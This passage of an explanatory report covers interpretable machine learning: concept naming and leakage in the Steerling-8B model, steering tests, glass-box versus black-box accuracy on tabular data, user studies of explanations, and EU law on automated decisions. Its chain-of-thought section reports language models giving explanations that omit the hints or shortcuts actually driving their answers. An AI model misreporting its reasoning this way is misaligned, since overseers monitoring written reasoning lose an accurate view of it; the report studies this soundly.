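Guide Labs tested the names in a small study. For each concept, it listed the words that are unusually common in passages labelled with that concept. Nine human annotators saw such lists for 100 concepts, without the names, and suggested names themselves. They judged that 55% of the lists they rated formed a recognisable concept, 27% were borderline and 17% were incoherent.

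Eight annotators then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from:

| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

This is decent evidence that a language model can name groups of words as well as people can. However, the word lists came from labelled text, not from the trained model's units, so the result doesn't depend on anything Steerling-8B learned, and the study can't detect leakage.

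Another measurement does concern the trained model. For a sample of known concepts, Guide Labs listed the tokens that each concept's direction favours most and had a language model rate how well the tokens matched the concept's name. The average was 3.81 out of 5 for the final version. This score supports the names as descriptions of what the units promote, but a unit can promote sports words and still respond partly to gender. Checking for this requires the kind of leakage test described above.

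To guard against leakage, Guide Labs replaced the model's own activations for known concepts with the labels early in training, much as Koh and colleagues did. It gradually reduced this to half the time, and then to zero in the next stage of training, because no labels are available when the model is in use. By the end, training the model to predict words well could again push extra information into the named units.

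### How much the concepts cover

Guide Labs measures coverage by adding up the sizes of the known total, the unknown total and the residual, and calculating the share that isn't residual. It reports the following for three stages of training, the last of which teaches the model to follow instructions:

| | First training | Second stage | Instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown concepts | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
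| Residual | 14.9% | 12.4% | 10.7% |
| Overlap between known and unknown (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

The 89.3% includes concepts without names, so it is not the share of the output that people can understand. In the "goal" example, coverage is also 89%, since (1.6 + 0.9) / 2.8 = 0.89, but the named concepts account for only 57%. An auditor should ask for the known share separately. Removing the residual would have raised coverage to 100% by definition, but Guide Labs tried this and kept the residual because the model became noticeably less capable without it.

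The overlap between known and unknown concepts rose sharply in instruction training, which means that they shared more information. Some of the effect that seems to come from a named concept may therefore also come from unnamed units in the side channel. The overlap measure detects only linear relationships, so it would miss one like that between *z* and |*z*|.

### An outside test

In March 2026, before Guide Labs published its paper, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether editing concepts could correct Steerling-8B's medical mistakes. They gave it 400 patient cases, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model detected 51 of the hazards. For each type of hazard, the team found the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed cases, then set them to various levels. They compared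 this with changing random concepts. The best result for the hazard concepts came, oddly, from switching them off. These are the results on the 132 hazards in cases that a physician had written:

| Concepts switched off | Missed hazards corrected, of 85 | Detected hazards lost, of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to the hazard | 17 | 25 |
| Random | 26 | 29 |

The difference between the two was not statistically significant, so the edits seem to have changed the model's behavior without steering it as intended. In a different language model, a direction that the team computed after training did better, correcting 19 of 79 missed hazards while causing the model to miss 4 of the 65 it had detected.

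The finished Steerling-8B model is designed to use only 32 of its 33,732 concepts at each position, so most activations should be near zero. Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% were below 0.01, which leaves about 27 concepts. This doesn't support their suggestion that the concepts contribute almost nothing to the output. A better explanation for the failed edits may be that the model had little medical skill to correct, since it flagged 35% of the hazardous cases but also 30% of the harmless ones. The team may also have tested a version without the later training for steering. Because they chose concepts by their activations and not by their names, the result is little evidence of whether the names are right. It shows that a user can't assume that editing a relevant concept will fix a mistake.

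Hewitt (2026) gives a more general reason for caution in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. In common language models, Hewitt found a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Adding together two directions that each worked for one task could also produce a direction for an unrelated task. Steerling-8B's last step is linear, so a direction there has a fixed effect on the logits. But its steering method adds directions in earlier layers, and later layers can transform them in complicated ways.

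### What Steerling-8B costs in performance

According to Madsen and colleagues, the base version of Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for similar open models that used 2 to 16 times more computing power. It averages 51.6 over seven benchmarks, 11% below the mean of 57.8 for six other models. It beats LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B but is well behind OLMo 2 7B, which averages 67.3. After instruction training, the gap widens to 26%, with Steerling-8B averaging 33.6 over six benchmarks and five other models averaging 45.4.

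These comparisons can't separate the performance lost to the concepts from the effect of less training. To isolate the effect of the concepts, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. It reports that the module shifts the loss (the error in predicting text) by a small amount that stays constant with scale.

The small models are an imperfect basis for this conclusion because the concept module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest models with concepts at an unusual disadvantage, which shrinks as models grow and makes the module look better with scale. Guide Labs acknowledges this bias. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is reasonably close, but the most direct test would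 be to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without the module.

### Other readable designs

Gao and colleagues call a language model intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path to the output, so that a change to those parts directly changes the output. This definition is close to nativeness, and a model can meet it even if its parts are named incorrectly. Their survey sorts the designs into five families. Additive models and B-cos networks belong to the family with transparent functions, and concept bottlenecks belong to the family that aligns internal quantities with human concepts.

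Another family of models separates the internal representation into parts. In a Backpack language model, every word has several fixed lists of numbers, meant to capture its different senses. The model adds up the lists for all the words in the text, with weights that depend on the context. A reader can inspect how much each sense contributes, but a conventional network still computes the weights.

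Mixture-of-experts models divide the computation into modules and use a router to select which ones process each input. These selections are easy to record, but knowing that a text went through module 12 explains little until someone has established what module 12 does.

The remaining family relies on sparsity. A weight-sparse transformer is a language model trained with most of its internal connections forced to zero. If a unit receives input from five others instead of thousands, a researcher has a realistic chance of tracing how it works. The units have no names, so the researcher has to propose a meaning for each and test it. Gao and colleagues warn that strong sparsity can make training harder and the model less capable. The approach is meant to make more of the calculation readable than Steerling-8B does, which names the quantities near the end and leaves the network before them as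 a black box.

### Why written reasoning is not an exact explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is easy to read, but it doesn't fully describe the calculation that produces the answer. The text can influence the answer because the model takes its own earlier words as input, but information that doesn't appear in the text can also influence it.

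In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four requirements for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the text must include every important cause, and the reasoning should be sound. They treat soundness as less strict because a chain of thought can accurately describe bad reasoning.

Earlier studies found several kinds of failure in language models' explanations of their own answers. In one, researchers arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct option was always in the same position. The models often picked that position and wrote detailed justifications that never mentioned it, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In another, researchers put an answer into the prompt. When the models used it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned this only about 25% of the time, and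 DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

A model's written explanation can also describe a valid method that the model didn't use. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found that it combined a rough estimate with something like a lookup table. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Someone who read only that description could not have discovered that the model had computed the sum differently.

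These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that tests with planted answers can overstate the problem. Even so, many researchers rely on a model's written reasoning without checking it. Of 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on such reasoning, 21.7% treated it as a real account of the model's computation in their method or safety argument. Among the 35 medical papers, 14 did so.

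Barez and colleagues still recommend using written reasoning to communicate with models and monitor them, as long as people test it before calling it an explanation. One test is to replace a step with its opposite and have the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the step probably didn't matter. Another test is to add a hint, see whether it changes the answer, and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Passing these tests is encouraging, but a shortcut like the one for 36 + 59 would show up only in the model's internal calculations.

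## Working out what a glass-box model costs in accuracy

A bank that uses an additive model can explain every refusal exactly. But if a black box would have predicted defaults better, the bank will lend to more people who can't repay and turn away more who could. In a 2001 essay, Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests, argued that the most accurate models tend to be complicated, so anyone who wants a simple one has to accept worse predictions. He called this the "Occam dilemma." Rudin holds that for noisy data in tables, such as loan or arrest records, the loss of accuracy is often close to zero.

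Breiman's essay also named the Rashomon effect, the existence of many equally good models. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that this effect undermines the Occam dilemma. If there are enough good models, some are probably simple, and an analyst can choose one without losing accuracy.

### Why noise should help simple models

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) expresses "enough good models" as a geometric condition. Each possible model is a point, and models that make similar predictions lie close together. Suppose that for any complicated model there is a points table whose predicted risks differ from it by at most 2 percentage points. If the Rashomon set contains some complicated model and everything within 2 percentage points of it, then it also contains that points table, which is therefore one of the good models. If the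 set contains four such regions that don't overlap, it contains at least four different points tables.

Noise makes the set large. Here it means variation in the outcome that the features can't predict, such as a borrower losing a job. Suppose one model errs on 1% of outcomes and another on 3%, and chance then flips 20% of the outcomes. A model with error *e* now has error 0.2 + 0.6*e*, so the two models err on 20.6% and 21.8%. This makes them much harder to tell apart. The gap between them has shrunk from 2 points to 1.2, and in a test on 1,000 people, the standard error of the better model's error rate has grown from 0.3 points to 1.3.

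*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also considers how analysts respond to noisy data. Complicated models fit chance patterns in noisy training records and then do worse on new records. An analyst who sees this during validation restricts the search to simpler models, for example by limiting tree depth. The share of models that fit about equally well, called the Rashomon ratio, is larger among these simpler models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) applies the geometric argument again to show that even simpler models with about the same accuracy are likely to exist.

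Noise also tends to make the good models disagree more about individual people, as Semenova and colleagues explain. A bank with noisy data may therefore find a simple model without losing accuracy, but it will also find more models that are equally accurate and would have treated a particular applicant differently.

The argument depends on two assumptions, that the data are noisy enough and that the simpler class of models can come close to the complicated ones. The second matters more, because it is nearly what a defender of black boxes would deny. For example, if an outcome depends on whether an odd number of ten switches are on, no additive model with pair terms can approximate the right function. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* acknowledges that it is easy to construct cases with extremely small Rashomon sets, although most real tabular datasets seem to have large ones.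 Even if a good simple model exists, no available software is guaranteed to find it.

An analyst usually can't check these conditions directly, but *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* hypothesizes that when many different algorithms perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large and contain a simple model. None of this necessarily applies to text, where Steerling-8B scored about a tenth below the average of similar models.

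### Studies that found little or no cost

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven standard machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. Searching over settings and cross-validating brought the total to 68,500 model runs. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. This rules out only the idea that an interpretable model must always be less accurate. There could still be a small loss of accuracy on average or a large one on some datasets.

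Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, gives figures for 40 yes-or-no prediction tasks, 24 of them real and 16 synthetic. LightGBM and XGBoost are widely used programs for boosted trees, and RuleFit adds up weighted if-then rules taken from trees. The scores are average AUCs:

| Model | Real | Synthetic | All 40 | Average number of parts |
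|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.9080 | 0.9350 | 0.9188 | 3,273 |
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 0.9295 | 0.9174 | 3,415 |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 0.9301 | 0.9168 | 1,708 |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 0.9289 | 0.9118 | 131 |

The EBM's overall lead comes from the synthetic datasets, many of which contain interactions between two features, which an EBM's pair terms are designed to model. On the real datasets, LightGBM leads by only 0.0014. The result is more convincing because Krishnamoorthy was introducing a different interpretable method and had no obvious reason to favor the EBM.

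The last column counts table cells for the EBM, leaves for the boosted trees, and rules or linear terms for RuleFit. By this count, an EBM is about as large as a LightGBM model. It is still far easier to read, because its cells form curves and grids that a person can look at one by one, but it is too large to memorize, unlike the CHADS₂ stroke score. The accuracy lost by using a glass-box model depends on how small the model has to be, since shrinking it to RuleFit's size lowers AUC by another 0.008 on the real datasets.

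In a much larger study, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used a 2022 health survey of 442,067 Americans to predict which of them had reported a past heart attack. They tuned the EBM and the other conventional models, and decided beforehand that a difference of up to 0.005 in AUC would not matter. The EBM had an AUC of 0.8430, and CatBoost, another program for boosted trees, had an AUC of 0.8439. None of the nine alternatives beat the EBM by more than the 0.005 margin. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the most accurate model took 19 minutes.

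But plain logistic regression scored 0.8405, only 0.0035 below the best model. A flexible model could gain very little accuracy on these data, so the study is a weak test of cases where it could gain more. The results fit the noise argument well, since ten very different methods scored within 0.0045 of each other.

### A leaderboard on which EBMs do worse

EBMs look much less competitive on TabArena, a public leaderboard for models of tabular data. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks and met their quality standards. They tested most models with the default settings and 200 random alternatives.

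TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system best known from chess. Two models play a match by predicting the same data, and the one with the smaller error wins. The ratings are chosen to fit the results of all the matches. If models A and B have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, the predicted chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so the scale needs a reference point. TabArena sets one by giving a random forest with default settings a rating of 1000.

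In 2025, the tuned and ensembled EBM had an Elo of 1292, against 1569 for the leader. ("Ensembled" means that the final prediction averages several versions of the model with different settings.) Since then, tabular foundation models have taken over the top of the table. These are large neural networks that learn from millions of tables in advance, most of them artificial. The user supplies the training records along with the new cases, and the network predicts without any further training. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, print the full leaderboard of 99 entries from around the end of October 2026. The EBM is 58th:

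| Model | Elo | Predicted share of matches the EBM wins | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (1st) | 1957 | 2% | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (4th) | 1859 | 3% | 7.6% |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled (25th) | 1411 | 29% | 17.1% |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled (58th) | 1254 | | 20.6% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1000 | 81% | 28.0% |

Improvability is the average share of a model's error that would disappear if the user switched to the best model for each dataset. Even the leading model has some, because no model is best on every dataset. The EBM's improvability was 14.4% in 2025, when the leader's was 6.4%. It has since risen to 20.6% because EBMs are now compared with better models.

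The EBM does relatively badly at predicting quantities such as prices. On the 13 datasets of this kind, its Elo is 1150, compared with 1515 for LightGBM, though the uncertainty is large with so few datasets. The gap is much smaller on the 38 classification datasets, where the EBM scores 1302 and LightGBM 1416.

### Why Elo scores don't transfer

A model with an Elo of 1150 on one leaderboard isn't necessarily worse than an EBM with 1254 on another. Cheng and colleagues also report results from BeyondArena, a benchmark with 142 datasets that sets the Elo of XGBoost with default settings to 1000. LightGBM has an Elo of 1411 on TabArena but 1150 on BeyondArena.

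Shifting one scale to match the other would not solve the problem, because the leaderboards use different datasets and the gaps between models differ too. On classification, TabPFN-3.5 leads LightGBM by 430 points on TabArena but by 234 on BeyondArena. With the first gap, it would be expected to win 92% of matches against LightGBM, and with the second, 79%. Scores can also change on a single leaderboard when new models are added. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developer's own report, gives the model 1866 points on TabArena in a field of 89 methods, compared with 1859 in a field of 99.

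BeyondArena's results don't include an EBM at all, so there is no score to convert in the first place.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from counting wins instead of measuring their size. If a black box beat an EBM by 0.001 of AUC on every dataset, its Elo rating would be far higher, but few users would notice the difference.

Improvability allows a rough translation. Suppose an EBM has an AUC of 0.900 on a classification dataset, so that its error, the distance from a perfect score, is 0.100. On TabArena's classification datasets, improvability is 22.1% for the EBM, 19.3% for LightGBM and 9.2% for TabPFN-3.5. The best model's error would then be about 0.078. Working back from there puts LightGBM at an AUC of about 0.903 and TabPFN-3.5 at about 0.914. (These are averages over datasets with different measures of error, so the last digit means little.)

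Seen this way, the EBM loses about 0.003 to boosted trees on TabArena and 0.0014 on Krishnamoorthy's real datasets, so the two results hardly conflict. It loses several times more to TabPFN-3.5, which would matter in many applications. For predictions of quantities, the same calculation suggests that if an EBM's typical error on house prices is €50,000, LightGBM's would be about €46,700 and TabPFN-3.5's about €43,000.

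Improvability can also mislead when models are nearly perfect. Prior Labs points to two datasets, on contaminated hazelnut spread and Polish company bankruptcies, where models already have AUCs above 0.997. Raising the AUC from 0.997 to 0.998 removes a third of the remaining error, so it counts as a big improvement even though the AUC has barely changed.

**Tuning** explains another part of the difference. These are the TabArena ratings for the same four programs at three levels of effort:

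| | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1192 | 1220 | 1254 |
| XGBoost | 1209 | 1336 | 1359 |
| LightGBM | 1184 | 1368 | 1411 |
| CatBoost | 1361 | 1389 | 1400 |

With default settings, the EBM is level with LightGBM and XGBoost, but tuning adds 184 points to LightGBM and only 28 to the EBM. A study that leaves every model at its defaults can therefore miss an accuracy gap that appears after tuning. The gap with CatBoost is visible even at default settings, because untuned CatBoost beats the best EBM.

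Ensembling additive models can remove their exact explanation, a problem the ratings don't show. An average of several additive models of house prices is still additive, since one can average their curves. For yes-or-no outcomes, this holds only if the ensemble averages log-odds rather than probabilities. Say one EBM gives a patient log-odds of 0, or 50%, and another gives 4, or 98%. The average probability is 74%, which corresponds to log-odds of about 1.05, but the averaged curves add up to 2. A hospital that averages the probabilities therefore no longer has an exact additive explanation. To keep one, it could average the log-odds or use a single EBM.

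Results also depend on which datasets a benchmark includes. TabArena leaves out tasks where the model must predict the future from past data, or make predictions for a group it has never seen, such as patients at a new hospital. BeyondArena includes them, and Prior Labs found that tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still did better than TabPFN-3.5 on its grouped, temporal and large datasets. A bank uses past loans to predict future ones, so its gain from a foundation model may be smaller than the gain measured on TabArena.

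Finally, the studies that found little loss of accuracy didn't include the strongest black boxes. Krishnamoorthy tested no foundation models. Kruschel and colleagues had finished a first version of their study by September 2024, before most of today's foundation models existed. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested two, TabICL and TabPFN v2, but with default settings these have TabArena ratings of 1303 and 1246, about the same as the EBM's. Their study doesn't show whether TabPFN-3.5 would have made more accurate predictions from the heart data.

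### Differences among glass-box models

Choosing the wrong glass-box model can also reduce accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, with nine methods for predicting quantities and seven for yes-or-no outcomes. For quantities, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, consistently performed best. Properties of a dataset, such as how close its relationships are to straight lines, also helped predict which method would perform best.

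For yes-or-no outcomes, the methods had no consistent ranking. Their results overlapped, and the same properties helped little in choosing between them. Trying several glass-box models therefore makes sense for predicting loan defaults, while an EBM is a reasonable starting point for predicting prices. Methods that search for especially small models took much longer to train.

This study includes no black boxes, so it can't show how much less accurate interpretable models are. EBMs were among the best interpretable methods for predicting quantities, but on TabArena they trail black boxes most on that kind of task.

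### Measuring the cost on one's own data

A bank can measure its own loss of accuracy, which it can't infer from these averages. It should first decide how much accuracy it is willing to give up, because once it has seen the results, it may be tempted to pick a margin that suits them. An AUC margin of 0.005 allows the glass box to misorder up to five more of every 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter than the black box does. Most managers will find it easier to think in money. Suppose the bank refuses the riskiest tenth of 10,000 applicants, and the black box catches 400 future defaulters this way while the EBM catches 390. If each default costs €5,000, the ten extra defaults mean that exact explanations cost the bank €50,000.

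#### Looking for leakage

The next step is to remove features that cause target leakage, which are those that are a consequence of the outcome or contain information that nobody would have at the time of the prediction. The features in the heart survey included a previous diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and a chest scan. People often get these because of heart trouble that doctors already know about, so they are little use for screening. With these features, all ten models had AUCs of about 0.89, similar to those in earlier publications. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models.

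Leakage can also hide how much accuracy a simple model loses. When one or two features nearly determine the outcome, any method can use them, and the models look more alike than they are. The ten models in the heart study were within 0.0028 of each other with the leaked features and 0.0045 without them, a small difference but in the expected direction. To find such features, the bank can check when each feature's value was recorded, then remove the doubtful ones in stages and see how far the scores fall. An EBM helps because a leaked feature tends to have a suspiciously strong curve.

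#### A fair comparison

Both models should get the same features, the same records and a comparable amount of tuning. Krishnamoorthy's study divides the data into five parts and holds out each in turn as a test. It tunes the model's settings by cross-validation within the other four parts, so the test records never influence the settings. If the model will predict future loans, the test records should also be more recent than the training records. Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their finished models, without refitting, to 430,755 people from the next year's survey, and the AUCs changed by less than 0.002.

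The bank then calculates the difference in AUC on the same test records, with an interval for its uncertainty. A non-inferiority test asks whether the glass box could plausibly be worse by more than the margin. An equivalence test also asks whether it could be better by more than the margin. Here are four possible results with a margin of 0.005, the last of them from the heart study:

| EBM's AUC minus the other model's | 90% interval | Conclusion |
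|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | −0.003 to +0.001 | Non-inferior and equivalent |
| −0.002 | −0.009 to +0.005 | Undecided |
| −0.008 | −0.010 to −0.006 | The loss is too large |
| +0.0042 | +0.0031 to +0.0053 | Non-inferior but not equivalent |

In the second row, the EBM could be worse by 0.009, even though the interval includes zero and the difference is "not statistically significant". People misread this row most often, by reporting that the models are equally good. The bank needs more test records before it can draw a conclusion.

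(In the last row, the other model is TabPFN v2, which was worse than the EBM. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this to the fact that they could give it only 10,000 records at a time.)

AUC measures only how well a model orders people, so the bank should check the probabilities separately. Bin Tareaf and colleagues trained their conventional models to give extra weight to the rare heart-attack cases. The weighting hardly affects the order, but it made the predicted risks wrong by 23 to 29 percentage points on average. An exact explanation of a risk that is 25 points too high would be of little use to a patient. When the researchers refitted the EBM without the weights, the average error fell to 0.3 points.

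Accuracy can also differ between groups. With one threshold for everybody, the EBM detected 89.0% of past heart attacks in men but only 75.4% in women. XGBoost had almost the same gap, so switching to a black box would not have helped here, though it might on other data.

#### Using the black box to improve the glass box

If the glass box fails the test, the black box may have learned an interaction that the EBM lacks. Krishnamoorthy warns that an EBM, which chooses feature pairs by how much they reduce the remaining error, can miss pairs whose features have almost no effect separately.

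Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, use a foundation model to find interactions. They fit TabPFN to the data, then apply a post-hoc method that lists the interactions important to its prediction for each record. The interactions that appear most often become terms in an EBM. They tested this on small datasets, with fewer than 2,000 records and ten features, and allowed between one and eight interactions. Among nine ways of choosing interactions, theirs had an average rank of 3.5 for predicting quantities, compared with 4.6 for the EBM's usual method. The choice of method mattered most when the EBM could have only a few interactions.

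On one collection of these datasets, they also ranked six models by average error. TabPFN had an average rank of 1.63, the improved EBM 2.26 and XGBoost 3.30. This is encouraging, but ranks don't measure how much error the new terms removed. Some of the new terms also involve three features, which makes them harder to draw and read than terms with two.

Post-hoc explanations are useful for suggesting interactions to add to an EBM, because the suggestions don't have to be right. If an interaction is useless, it won't improve the EBM's accuracy on new records, and the analyst can drop it. The final comparison needs test records that weren't used to choose the terms. Otherwise, interactions that happened to fit those records will inflate the EBM's measured accuracy.

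*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) uses a foundation model to find the training records most similar to each new case, then fits a linear model that corrects a general linear model for that case. The method trailed TabICLv2, the foundation model it was based on, by 1.1 percentage points on average, and beat CatBoost in 266 of 386 classification tests.

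The contributions to each prediction add up exactly to a score for each class, but the weights are different for every person, as in a self-explaining neural network. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions don't show how features influence the choice of similar records. Their method recovers much of the accuracy that an additive model can lose, but it lacks the additive model's fixed curves.

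## Giving the explanation to the people who need it

A bank that gives up some accuracy for exact explanations assumes the explanations will help someone. A loan officer might use one to catch a mistake, or an applicant might use one to improve a second application. In experiments, explanations help less often than one might expect, and whether they help depends on what the reader wants to know.

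### Experiments with visible models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in a New York neighbourhood. Most of them had help from a linear regression that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some saw its coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. The apartments and the predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

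In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature model's coefficients guessed its predictions best, so they had learned how it worked. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people given an eight-feature black box followed theirs, although on average they would have done better to accept the model's predictions unchanged.

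The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was meant to test whether people would notice a bad prediction. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it predicted a price $700,000 higher than for the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the coefficients had the information to notice this, yet their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who couldn't. A repeat with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels gave the same results.

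The likely reason is that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of visible coefficients disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but made no significant difference when there was one.

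The participants were laypeople recruited online, working with one kind of model. The researchers themselves had used the coefficients to work out that the model would predict badly for an apartment with too many bathrooms. An exact explanation may therefore be more useful to someone who has time to study a model than to someone who works through one case after another.

### Data scientists trust the plots too

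Expertise doesn't solve the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted faults in census data on incomes and gave eleven data scientists a model trained on the data. The participants saw plots of either an additive model's own curves or SHAP values. One fault set the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income spike at that age. Only four of the eleven questioned it. A participant with the additive model said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

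The team then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them plots with rearranged labels that made the least important features appear the most important. People with the additive model read their plots more accurately than people with SHAP, found the work less demanding, and were more likely to doubt the model when the labels were wrong. These results favour glass boxes, but the SHAP plots explained a different model, and two of the researchers had helped write the additive-model software. About two-thirds of all participants still rated the model as ready to use.

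### A points table against SHAP

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, compared the two kinds of explanation directly. In the experiment, 400 French adults imagined that an algorithm with six inputs had refused them a loan of €1,500. A quarter of them got no explanation, a quarter a points table, and a quarter the Shapley values of a neural network. The rest got two "what if" statements, giving the loan amount and the duration at which the network would have said yes. Everyone then answered two questions on each of three subjects. These are the average numbers of correct answers:

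| Subject | No explanation | Points table | Shapley values | What-if statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts counted for or against me | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| How to change my application | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| What would happen with other facts | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Shapley values were good for learning which facts had counted against the applicant. They were almost useless for deciding what to change, as expected, because only the points table lists contributions for values other than the applicant's own. Even so, people given Shapley values felt significantly more able to decide what to change than people given no explanation. The what-if statements helped with the two facts they mentioned but made people worse at predicting anything else.

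The table had only six lines, so the result may not carry over to an EBM with dozens of curves. One of the correct answers was also odd, in that applicants would have improved their chances by asking for €3,500 instead of €1,500. People with the points table could work this out, but it reflects the model more than sensible borrowing.

How clear an explanation seems is different from how well people can use it. *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) found that users' ratings of explainability did not decline steadily as models became more accurate, contrary to the usual diagrams. But those ratings measure perception, and the Shapley group's perception was wrong in John-Mathews's experiment.

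### Newer experiments

Two recent studies mostly support the earlier findings. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict bicycle rentals with the help of an additive model. Only some saw the model's curves. 180 of the 280 had to decide beforehand whether to rely on the model at all. Seeing the curves made them only slightly more willing to do so, and the difference was not statistically significant. Being allowed to adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles had a clear effect. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the curves.

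*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in missing features, on 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Across 3,735 case reviews, no version reliably made decisions more accurate than giving no explanation. Three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50 to 60%. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is a poor result in fraud detection, where analysts are supposed to catch the model's errors. The accuracy estimates are imprecise, though. The best version multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.19, with a standard error of 0.23, so it may have helped or done nothing.

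The version with a baseline of zero did best on a faithfulness test that removes the top-ranked features, but analysts rated it the least clear. A good faithfulness score therefore can't replace testing the explanation with its readers.

### What European law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency later gave her information that showed very good credit, and told her that it had weighted certain facts about her equally. An Austrian court asked what information the agency had to give her under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law.

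In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show the person which of their data the decision used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself. A company can't avoid this duty by saying that its system is too complicated. The Court added that the Austrian judges could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

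The judgment doesn't discuss points tables or SHAP, so whether either satisfies it is a matter of interpretation. A points table seems likely to, because it is the procedure actually applied. If the lender requires a score of 360, it could write to the applicant from the credit table who scored 348: "Using more than 59.4% of your revolving credit lowered your score by 13 points. Using 26.3% or less would have raised it by 8 instead, and your score of 369 would have been enough." This explanation is short and exact, and it tells the applicant what would have changed the result.

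Sending all sixteen variables with every band might not be concise enough. A line for the "external risk estimate" might not be understandable enough unless the lender also explained where the estimate came from.

A SHAP ranking is harder to defend. It can show applicants which facts weighed most against them, and the Court doesn't require companies to disclose the full algorithm. But the ranking doesn't describe the procedure used to reach the decision, and it doesn't show what would have changed the result. If it uses conditional SHAP values, it may include a fact that the model didn't use. A lender with a black box could do better by changing the applicant's data, running the model again and reporting the new decision. These reports are exact for the changes tested, however the model works. John-Mathews's results suggest that applicants could act on them but would learn little about the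 rest of the model.

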